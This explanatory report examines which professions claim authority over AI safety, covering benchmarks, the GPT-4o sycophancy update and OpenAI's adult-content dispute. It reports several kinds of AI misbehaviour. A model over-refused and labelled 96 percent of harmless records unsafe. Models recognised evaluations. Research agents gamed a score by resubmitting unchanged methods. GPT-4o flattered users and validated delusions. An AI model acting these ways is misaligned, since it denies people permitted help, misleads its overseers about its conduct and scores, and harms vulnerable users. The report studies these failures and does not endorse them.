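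Safety rankings of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first at not carrying out harmful tasks but last at recognizing harmless activity, because it labeled 96 percent of harmless records unsafe. On one benchmark's main score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with usable results. Wang and colleagues stress that the benchmarks test different behaviors, so disagreement does not make any of them invalid. But if a team reports one result as "the safety score," a rival team can dispute it by citing a different benchmark.

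The difficulty arises partly because a safety score includes a judgment about harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is more capable than GPT-2 but might count as less safe because it could help design a weapon. Deciding how much that possibility should matter takes more than machine-learning skill, so lawyers, policy staff and responsible-AI staff can all claim a role in designing the test.

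A test result is also weaker evidence if the model can tell the test from real use, and frontier models often can, according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) in *EvalDetectBench*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case that Anthropic reported in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. But recognizing a test does not always change behavior. The same paper cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, also treats awareness of a test and the effect of that awareness on behavior as separate questions.

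Members of established professions also decline to give opinions, so the evaluator's refusal need not show a lack of expertise. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence issues a disclaimer of opinion, and lenders and regulators take notice. An AI evaluator has the same authority only if somebody in the lab has to act on the refusal.

### Candidates for distinct knowledge

The closest thing to a general theory of safety research is Navaie's (2026) account of its standard of proof, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie argues that capability researchers show what a model can do and report its average performance, while alignment researchers have to show what a model will not do, even under pressure, and put a limit on the worst case. For alignment researchers, if a model passes 99.9 percent of tests, the 0.1 percent it fails matters most. Navaie borrows much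 of this reasoning from aviation, medicine and nuclear power, so safety engineers in those fields could claim it too. None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot study cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attack test of its main claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it, but if the pattern holds, other groups usually have to take alignment findings on trust.

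Tests for dangerous capabilities have the best record of producing diagnoses that others accept. OpenAI's leadership accepted that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and limited access to functions that many customers would have wanted. A working attack is persuasive because a security engineer can run it. Biological tests are easier to dispute, as the effect of counting Astra's refusals showed. Much of the knowledge behind both kinds of test belongs to biologists and security experts. The testers add a real but narrow specialty in drawing out a model's full ability and relating it to a threshold.

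Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, is harder for another group to imitate. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A reliable version of this technique would help with the problem that led the outside evaluator to give up. But Hua and colleagues knew what to look for because they had planted the behavior, and the method requires access to the model's internals. A product manager also has no simple way to check such a finding, so for now it is probably more useful as support for a diagnosis than as the sole reason to delay a release.

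A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other industries developed the method, and AI researchers are adapting it. Because a safety case sets out its claims and assumptions, a security engineer or lawyer can challenge one step without knowing how to train a model. This makes the conclusion easier for other groups to accept, but it also lets them take part in the work. It is too early to know whether a research team would stop a training run because of a safety case.

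Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and monitors can read it for signs of misconduct. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, monitored AI agents doing alignment research this way. Their monitor, itself a model, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and one had written, "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A sentence like that is clear enough that anyone can accept the diagnosis, and making it doesn't take an alignment researcher. Judging when written reasoning reveals what actually drives a model's behavior is harder, and alignment researchers have a better claim to expertise there.

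### A community without a license

AI safety has no standard degree or examination, but newcomers still learn what to read, which problems matter and how to argue about them. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how this happens in an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The community grew out of overlapping circles interested in effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good), longtermism (giving great weight to the far future) and threats to human survival. Ahmed and colleagues examined its web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organizations.

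The AI safety community does some of what a professional association does. It gives researchers colleagues outside their employer whose respect they want to keep, and a common vocabulary they can still use when they change jobs. But it cannot bar anyone from the work, and its shared moral convictions give rivals a reason to treat its diagnoses as beliefs rather than expert knowledge. It also includes only some of the staff who handle risk. Ahmed and colleagues distinguish it from the "AI ethics" community, which concentrates on present harms and whose concerns are closer to those of responsible-AI teams.

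Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, AI safety researchers escaped the baggage of academia but perhaps lost some of its strengths. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) complained more specifically that AI safety is not yet mature enough to accept studies of people as a necessary part of evaluation. If many harms arise from how people use a model, social scientists have part of the relevant expertise, but the AI safety community has been slow to include them.

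A few lawyers want to create an AI profession by law. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, proposed that American legislators require a license to build AI. A body of AI engineers would set the entry requirements and write binding codes of practice, and engineers who broke them could lose their licenses or face malpractice suits. This would mainly appeal to lab staff as protection from their managers, because an engineer could refuse a deadline that violated the code. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, developed the plan for commercial AI products. In late 2023, Jacob Turner and Tristan Goodman likewise proposed in the Law Gazette that Britain regulate anyone paid to develop AI systems, whatever their job title or degree, as its financial regulators regulate people in certain roles.

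One objection to licensing AI developers is that the field has no settled standards to enforce. Sharma replies that medicine and law also began with crude minimum rules, and that developers already know how to test for bias and attack their own systems. That is a fair answer for basic competence, but the disagreements among safety benchmarks suggest that it would be hard for a code to define when a frontier model is safe enough to release. Another objection is that boards and executives decide what to build. Sharma compares engineers to hospital doctors, whose clinical duties limit what administrators can demand. But a doctor treats a particular patient, whereas hundreds of people may contribute to one model, and it is unclear whose refusal would stop it. A third objection is that licensing would slow growth. Turner and Goodman reply that customers would trust certified developers more, but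 they do not estimate the costs.

The proposals would also do less for safety teams than their supporters might expect. They would license AI engineers in general, including capability researchers, and make each of them responsible for building safely. A licensed capability researcher could then argue that a separate safety team had no special right to judge the work.

### When a model performs the inference

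A study by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, raises a different problem for expert authority because AI agents did the research. The agents, built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten alignment failures in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and leaks of private information. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and used the score to choose their next attempt. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed on three to five benchmarks. It was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged general ability. For all ten failures, the top method also beat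 the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They averaged two and a half years of AI safety work and had up to eight hours per idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison was not direct, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upward, and researchers at frontier labs might have had stronger ideas. Two of the three authors were affiliated with Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models can do this work.

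A separate finding casts more doubt on the value of human expertise. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well, so on these tasks an experienced researcher's judgment about where to begin added no measurable benefit.

In Abbott's terms, the agents took over the inference from a known failure to its treatment, and did much of the treatment too. People still did most of the diagnosis, because they chose the failures, defined the behavior to look for and selected the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labor, in which humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and humans refine them. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150. At that price, a product team with a suitable benchmark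 could look for its own fix without asking the alignment team, much as clerical workers took over cataloguing from librarians.

Alignment researchers would then depend more on work that is hard to score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that much alignment research is of this kind, and that automated researchers could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A lab would then be confident in a misaligned model. This is a reason to keep human experts involved, but it gives them only limited authority because, if the paper is right, they could miss the errors too.

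Human researchers have a better claim to expertise in failures that nobody has defined yet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth testing. Someone first has to notice the behavior and persuade colleagues that it is a problem. A security engineer reading incident reports or a trust-and-safety analyst reading user complaints may notice it before an alignment researcher does.

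## Competing claims over how a model should behave

A harmful conversation is harder to classify than a cyberattack. In a hypothetical case, a man tells a chatbot that he has hardly slept for three days, that he has found a formula that overturns physics, and that his wife wants him to see a doctor. The chatbot replies that great thinkers have always been doubted, and offers to help him write to a university. The reply contains no dangerous information, and the man probably likes it. Several groups of staff could still claim the problem, and each would test and correct it differently.

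| Class | What went wrong | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment failure | Training rewarded approval, so the model learned to please the user at his expense | Ask the same question with and without hints of the answer the user wants, and count how often the model changes its answer | Change the reward signals and retrain |
| Content-policy question | The rule for conversations about possible mania is missing, vague or not followed | Grade replies against a written rule | Write or amend the rule and add examples to the training data |
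| Fairness problem | The model notices distress less often in some groups of people | Compare replies to matched conversations in different languages, dialects and age groups | Collect better data for the groups with worse results |
| Abuse | The user talked the model out of its safeguards, or is at risk of harm that the company should act on | Search conversations for attempts to defeat safeguards and for signs of self-harm | Block the reply, restrict the account or send the case to a human reviewer |
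| Product quality | The model's tone is irritating and its advice is poor | Show users two versions and compare their ratings and how often they return | Adjust the default personality or offer a choice of personalities |

A reply can fail one of these tests and pass the others. If the man pressed the thumbs-up button, the reply would count as a success in a product trial. A model that flattered everyone equally would pass the fairness test, and a search for users who break the rules would find nothing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, which makes it an alignment problem. A psychiatrist might object that the most important fact in the conversation is the three days without sleep.

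The remedies also differ in how many people they affect. Retraining changes the replies everyone gets, including people who were never at risk. Sending the case to a reviewer affects one man, but the reviewer has to read his private conversation, so lawyers would also want a say in the decision.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated version, fully released on April 25, 2025, flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then published a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

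According to the fuller account, the problem began in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI scores a model's responses on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

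Most of the evidence before launch was favorable. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions without involving users, generally looked good, including those on behavior. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

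The contrary evidence came from expert testers, experienced model designers who talk to each new version in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of these impressions alone. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

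For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and identified the groups behind this decision. The vibe check belonged to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The product team, by contrast, cared about how often people returned to ChatGPT each day or week. Four employees told the reporters that users in the trial preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily.

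The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers had diagnosed the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though the company had discussed the risk for some time. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed it internally but never recorded it as a formal test result. Either way, the team had no sycophancy score to weigh against the product team's figures. Testing for sycophancy was possible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

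Users complained almost immediately. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included the one the company was restoring. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March update's gains in math, science and coding.

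OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, as it did with other safety risks, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Before this, it had used its measures of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, an earlier trial with volunteers.

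OpenAI did not say who would decide whether testers' unease was serious enough to stop an update. Someone has to, because vague impressions can be wrong, and a company that delayed every update somebody disliked would release very little. One correct warning is weak evidence of how reliable the testers are. To weigh their judgment fairly, OpenAI would need a record of the times they were uneasy and nothing went wrong, and it has not published one.

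### The teams that shape ChatGPT's character

At the time of the episode, the Model Behavior team's claim to expertise rested largely on taste, which is hard to imitate but also hard to defend against quantitative evidence. A job-board copy of OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advertisement from June 2025 describes a small team of "expert tastemakers, designers, PMs, and researchers" who worked across the company and took responsibility for how its models behaved.

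According to KnowTechie's *OpenAI reshuffles AI personality team, starts new OAI Labs*, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a September 2025 memo that the roughly 14 researchers on the Model Behavior team would join Post Training and report to its leader, Max Schwarzer. Post Training refines a model after its initial training on text. Joanne Jang, who had founded Model Behavior, left the team to start a new group working on interfaces. The move probably brought the researchers closer to the reward signals that had caused the trouble in April. It also meant that anyone who thought a new model felt wrong would have to tell the manager responsible for training it.

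By August 2026 several post-training groups at OpenAI were claiming parts of the same work. The *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advertisement for the Personality and Model Behavior team emphasizes models that suit individual users. An advertisement with the same title makes the Model Experience team responsible for ChatGPT's "default character and behavior". A third, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, covers the models behind OpenAI's agents. The first two ask for strong machine-learning engineering skills, and neither mentions tastemakers. The advertisements suggest that OpenAI now treats a model's character as something for researchers to build and measure, although recruitment advertisements can exaggerate a team's importance.

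Model Policy, a different team, writes rules for what a model should do in sensitive situations. It belongs to Safety Systems, the department that also runs OpenAI's safety reviews. OpenAI's 2026 *Model Policy Manager* advertisement lists catastrophic risk, mental health and teen safety among the team's subjects. The team sorts requests into detailed categories, which guide training data, tests and monitoring. A job-board copy of the advertisement from late 2024 placed the same job in a "Human-AI Interaction team" that dealt with misinformation and health. The 2026 job offered $207,000 to $295,000, while Personality and Model Behavior researchers were offered $295,000 to $555,000. Much of that gap surely reflects the market for machine-learning engineers, but it is also a rough sign of whose skills the company finds hardest to replace.

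Andrea Vallone founded Model Policy at OpenAI and spent her last year there leading research on how models should respond to emotional dependence and mental distress. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* reported in November 2025 that she would leave at the end of the year. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team under Jan Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. If she continued the same work there, whether it is called model policy or alignment would depend partly on how each lab organizes its teams.

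The product side also had a claim to authority over users' mental health. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of Applications, was heading the company's mental health initiative. She ran everything except research and computing infrastructure, which Altman continued to oversee. Product leaders can change a screen, add parental controls or set a different quarterly goal, which a rule for the model can't do, but they are also responsible for the product's growth.

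Growth and safety were hard to separate in this case. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but the finding still makes daily use a poor measure of whether a product is good for people.

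After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its Safety Systems team, then led by Johannes Heidecke, analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people. OpenAI had not looked for such cases before that year. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, so they treated harmful conversations mainly as abuse. GPT-5 was less inclined to validate delusions, but some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

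Heidecke has since left his post. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, citing Wired, describes a July 2026 plan to put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a new vice president of research and safety. Model Policy and the post-training teams would then both belong to research, at least formally.

### The dispute over adult content

OpenAI's staff argued about intimate chatbots long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika was using OpenAI's technology in its app for creating AI companions, and many users were falling in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the underlying model handled eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought the partnership was risky, while others argued that adults should be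 free to do as they wished. OpenAI and Replika eventually ended their partnership, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

Altman reopened the question in October 2025 by announcing that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reported that Altman defended the decision after it drew criticism. Altman left the choice of content to adult users and treated the health risk as mostly under control, saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" that had made it cautious.

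OpenAI had recently formed a council of outside experts on mental health and human-computer interaction, and planned to ask it how erotica in ChatGPT's proposed "Adult Mode" might affect users' well-being. The council unanimously opposed the feature, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which cites the Financial Times. One member warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". Another objection was that the age-checking system mistook minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases. ChatGPT has 100 million underage users a week, according to the same report, so an error of that size could give millions of children access.

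After two delays, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from all three groups. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. These accounts could both be true, since critics may have persuaded the company that it knew too little, but no published report establishes which objection was decisive. The council had only an advisory role, and its psychologists lacked the investors' leverage.

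The dispute became more bitter after OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, whose team wrote rules and safeguards for the use of its products. She had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI fired her in January 2026 over an allegation of sex discrimination against a male employee. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work. TechSpot gives a similar account but relies on the same newspaper, so it adds no independent confirmation. The timing alone does not show that OpenAI punished her for her views, but colleagues who shared them may have become more careful about saying so.

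### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave. Each document also settles disagreements between people, because whoever writes it decides which questions are closed and who may reopen them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since, sets an order of authority. Only OpenAI can change some rules, developers who build products on the model can adjust others, and users can adjust what remains. OpenAI decides how much developers and users can adjust, and it also decides on amendments to the spec. After the sycophancy episode, it wrote that it was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior, and in August 2025 it published the results of asking about 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses. The public's role was advisory, since OpenAI adopted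 some of the resulting proposals and declined others.

The first Model Spec also stated that OpenAI was exploring whether it could responsibly allow erotica in age-appropriate settings. Later revisions did not settle the question. Altman announced an answer on social media, and the company withdrew it five months later.

The sycophancy episode shows a more practical limit. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and the expert testers knew the document well. But no launch test measured sycophancy, and a new reward signal encouraged it. Compliance with the Model Spec was only one of several factors in OpenAI's reward signals. The people who choose those signals and write the tests can therefore influence a model's behavior more than the people who draft its principles.

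The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 credits individual authors. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote substantial parts, and Chris Olah, best known for interpretability research, drafted much of the material on the model's nature and psychology. Anthropic also asked outside experts in fields such as law, theology and psychology for comments, and collected feedback from Claude models. Philosophers are therefore central to this work, as they are at few other companies, while clinicians and other specialists mostly comment.

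The constitution takes precedence over Anthropic's more specific guidelines. A specialist who writes guidance on medical questions, for instance, has to work within principles that someone else drafted, which in Abbott's terms is a form of subordination. Anthropic expects to amend the document and needs no outside body's approval to do so. If the people who direct Claude disagree about safety, the constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's "official processes" for making decisions. An employee who writes instructions for Claude has the same standing as a customer who does so, and cannot overrule the document by citing a job title. But the constitution does not specify which departments take part in those processes, so departments still contest authority outside the text.

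The constitution relies more on explaining values and asking for judgment, while the Model Spec contains more explicit rules and examples. This difference in degree affects who can evaluate a model's replies. An engineer or a contractor can check a reply against a clear rule, but deciding whether it showed good judgment takes more inference, which favors whoever the company recognizes as an expert on character.

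### Social workers' claim to a decision role

Industry staff wrote these documents and ran these tests, but established professions have long treated problems like that of the man in the invented case. Yoo and colleagues, all at the University of Michigan's School of Social Work, argue that social workers should hold decision roles in technology companies, human service organizations and policy institutions. They object that clinical experts in this field are usually consulted but seldom decide, so they want more than what Abbott calls an advisory settlement.

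Part of their case is that AI has moved into social workers' territory. Maryland, for example, has contracted with Anthropic for an assistant that will help residents apply for food aid and Medicaid and help caseworkers check documents. The decisions that matter to those residents come long before a caseworker sees the tool. Product designers choose the order of the questions and the default option, which a person in crisis is unlikely to change. Data scientists set the score at which a system acts. When a crisis service ranks contacts by predicted severity, that score affects who gets help first.

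The other part of the argument is about knowledge. Yoo and colleagues compare the nine competencies that American social-work education requires with the tasks of a product manager, and conclude that the degree already teaches much of the method. In one example of what Abbott called abstraction, they liken contextual inquiry, in which designers observe and interview people as they work, to a social worker's assessment of a client in the setting where the problem occurs.

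The parallel is reasonable, but it does not show that social workers would make better product decisions than the people who make them now. The evidence that experts are excluded is also indirect. Yoo and colleagues cite a review of 24 digital mental health tools in which clinicians took part in 17 of the studies. The review found that none of the tools' users reached the level of decision-maker, but this finding did not cover clinicians, and the review did not count social workers separately.

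Social workers would also have competitors. OpenAI hired a full-time psychiatrist in March 2025, according to Gizmodo, and physicians and psychologists can make similar claims about users in distress. Social workers can point out that they are more numerous. The United States had 221,791 licensed clinical social workers in 2020, more than any other licensed behavioral health specialty. Their experience also extends beyond diagnosis to benefits, housing and families. A psychiatrist might recognize mania in the sleepless man's messages, while a social worker might pay more attention to his wife, who had already noticed that something was wrong.

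A social worker who became a product manager would not automatically gain the authority to act on that knowledge, since product managers work mostly through influence. They could also face a conflict between their professional duties to vulnerable people and a target for daily users. Yoo and colleagues describe a stronger position in British health care, where NHS England requires makers of health information technology, and the organizations that deploy it, to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer. The officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and is accountable for the system's safety documentation. The company can replace the officer, but not with a product manager who has no clinical registration.

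## How staff without formal authority gain a say over products

Few risk staff in technology companies have the kind of decision-making role that Yoo and colleagues want for social workers. Most risk staff have to persuade the people who control a product to change it, and much of the argument is about what kind of problem the company has.

### Framing contests

In *Framing Contests*, Kaplan (2008) used ethnographic techniques to follow the day-to-day work of people in one firm as they made strategy under uncertainty. She concentrated on "frames", which managers use to make sense of ambiguous information. People in the firm had different frames about where the market was heading and what kinds of solutions were appropriate. When their frames conflicted over a strategic choice, they entered what Kaplan called a framing contest, in which they tried to get the firm to act on their own frame.

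In Abbott's similar account of diagnosis, a group that persuades colleagues to accept its definition of a problem also makes its own expertise relevant. But a framing contest can occur between any colleagues, whether or not they belong to a profession, and can end without either side losing. In remarks published by the Rotman School of Management, Kaplan explained that people resolve a contest by realigning their frame so that it neutralizes the opposition or wins it over. They need only enough agreement for a decision to go forward.

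In the invented case of the model that finds software flaws, security engineers who call the model a weapon would probably lose to a product manager with a list of interested customers. They might do better by arguing that customers will not trust a code-checking tool that also helps criminals break into their systems. The product manager could then accept the safeguards and keep the product. But Kaplan describes frames as constraints as well as resources. Once the engineers had defended one safeguard as a way to keep customers, they would find it harder to defend another that customers dislike.

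### Recasting a moral concern as a business one

Interviews with responsible-AI staff offer more direct evidence of how such arguments work in technology companies. In 2021 Rakova and colleagues reported that weak, unaccountable decision-making and haphazard priorities held back responsible-AI work. In 2023 Ali and colleagues described the staff as "ethics entrepreneurs", employees who try to establish new practices without much power. They found that companies' ethical principles and structures were often disconnected from what happened to products. Ahlawat and colleagues, who summarize both studies, asked separately whether ethics staff could establish a practice, such as a test or a review, and whether the practice changed any products.

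At one company, ethics staff got a fairness measure added to the system that product teams used for A/B tests, so engineers could see it next to their business figures. But a participant who described this work said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

Participants found that connecting a concern with regulation was the most effective way to make a product team act. One said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Ethics staff can use the lawyers' authority in this way, but the lawyers then decide which concerns count. One participant had worked on transparency and on explaining models' decisions to users before the team moved to compliance, and thought the team was now doing the right thing for the company but "not for the people who are actually going to be using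 these products".

Another tactic is to present an ethical problem as a defect in the product. Staff described unequal treatment of users as an inconsistent user experience, and false or abusive output as a reason for customers to go elsewhere. Some chose this language to avoid an argument about values, while others believed that an ethical product was a better one. The approach works best for problems that affect many users. An engineer who wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement met resistance because, as the engineer put it, this "little sliver of content" would not advance the product team's main goals.

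A business argument for a moral concern works only while acting on that concern also serves the business. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today" if it involved a strong trade-off against product results and there was no legal risk in the near or medium term. An argument about customer satisfaction also leaves little place for people who are harmed by a product but do not use it. A business argument can even favor a harmful change, as it would have with the GPT-4o update, which users in the trial preferred. In other cases it leads to the wrong remedy. One participant criticized blocking outputs that contain certain identity terms. Blocking protects the company, because a model that never mentions a minority cannot insult it, but it also erases that minority from the product.

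Ethics staff have more influence when the company's reputation is at risk. During elections, public unrest or a scandal, product teams let them make changes that they would normally resist, and some of these changes last. One engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during such periods, and it led to a broader project. The drawback of relying on crises is that the company may wait for one before it acts. Participants from different companies said that people inside had known before release about some of the generative AI problems that later dominated the news. Haste also produces poor fixes. One company introduced a list of blocked terms across all its products before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

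A later study, *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025), suggests that these difficulties extend beyond specialist ethics teams. It reports structured interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom whose employers used AI in their core business. Nine worked in data analytics, IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, and only one in trust and safety. Interviewees said that testing for bias was usually informal and depended on somebody's personal interest. Some had noticed bias but felt unable to act, because they expected resistance or because leaders had dismissed the issue before. A senior data analyst described giving executives a choice of model designs with different levels of bias and profit, and said they chose mainly according to their financial targets.

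### Relationships, useful labor and early access

Ethics staff have to know that a problem exists before they can frame it. Ahlawat and colleagues found that they relied on personal relationships in companies that did not require product teams to share information. They ran workshops, publicized their past work and looked for people who would let them test an idea on a real product. These efforts could lead to productive collaborations, but they took time away from measuring and fixing problems. Engineers and researchers often did this work outside their formal duties. Those who agreed to help often had a personal interest in ethics or fairness. A team that depends on volunteers may therefore spend its time on products whose managers are already careful.

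Product teams cooperate more readily with staff who do useful work for them. Some ethics teams extended the tests that a product team was already running, so that work could start sooner. Others built tools that any team in the company could use to detect harmful content. Reviews could also begin as an optional service. At one stage, staff were "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part in one such review, which later became compulsory with leaders' support. At one company, the responsible-AI review became part of the release process, alongside the privacy, accessibility and security reviews.

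Doing this kind of work does not give staff control over decisions. Participants had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring a problem does not require the product team to change its plans. Tools made quickly for one product were hard to reuse, while building general ones took time away from urgent problems. If a tool works well enough for product teams to run it themselves, they may have less reason to consult the people who made it.

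Staff who get involved early in design can seek more thorough remedies, such as collecting better training data. One participant said product teams nearly always considered responsible AI at the very end, so this person recommended fixes that were still possible at that stage. Another joined a major project three months before launch and summarized the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

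Staff who get involved early have to argue about harm before they have much evidence of it. The product team can already describe features, dates and expected revenue, while the ethics team is predicting how people might misuse something that does not exist yet. Some teams also kept their release dates secret, which made it hard to know what counted as early.

Even well-informed staff may have to settle for part of what they want. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because of possible misuse. The product team refused because it considered the function an important selling point. The product team had the final say on the eventual compromise, in which it kept the function but accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

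### Authority through menial work

Formal authority would help these staff, but others might still ignore their advice. In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) compared two groups of safety specialists at an American research university: health physicists, who oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers, who oversaw biological ones. Both groups had a legal mandate, similar qualifications and a role in licensing laboratories, and they shared responsibility for 71 laboratories that used both kinds of material. Huising observed the specialists five days a week for four months, then several days a month for another 22 months, and conducted 61 interviews.

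The two groups differed in how much "scut work" they did, a term from medicine for menial tasks that require no professional expertise. The biosafety officers reviewed research plans, trained researchers and inspected each laboratory once a year. They left waste collection and spills to contractors, other university staff and the laboratories themselves. The health physicists did the same expert work but also collected waste, delivered supplies and tested floors and sinks for contamination, so they visited each laboratory at least once every two weeks.

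On these visits, the health physicists learned things that were not in a research plan, such as which laboratories were tense because a publication was close. One health physicist with 40 years' experience watched those laboratories more carefully, because that was when researchers made mistakes. The health physicists also did favors, such as moving a professor's equipment into their own laboratory during building work. When one of them found a contaminated needle in the wrong container, he listened to a researcher's complaints about the training, told her laboratory to correct the mistake and arranged new training within a week, all without any manager hearing about it. By contrast, a biosafety officer who found beer in a laboratory refrigerator went straight to the professor in charge.

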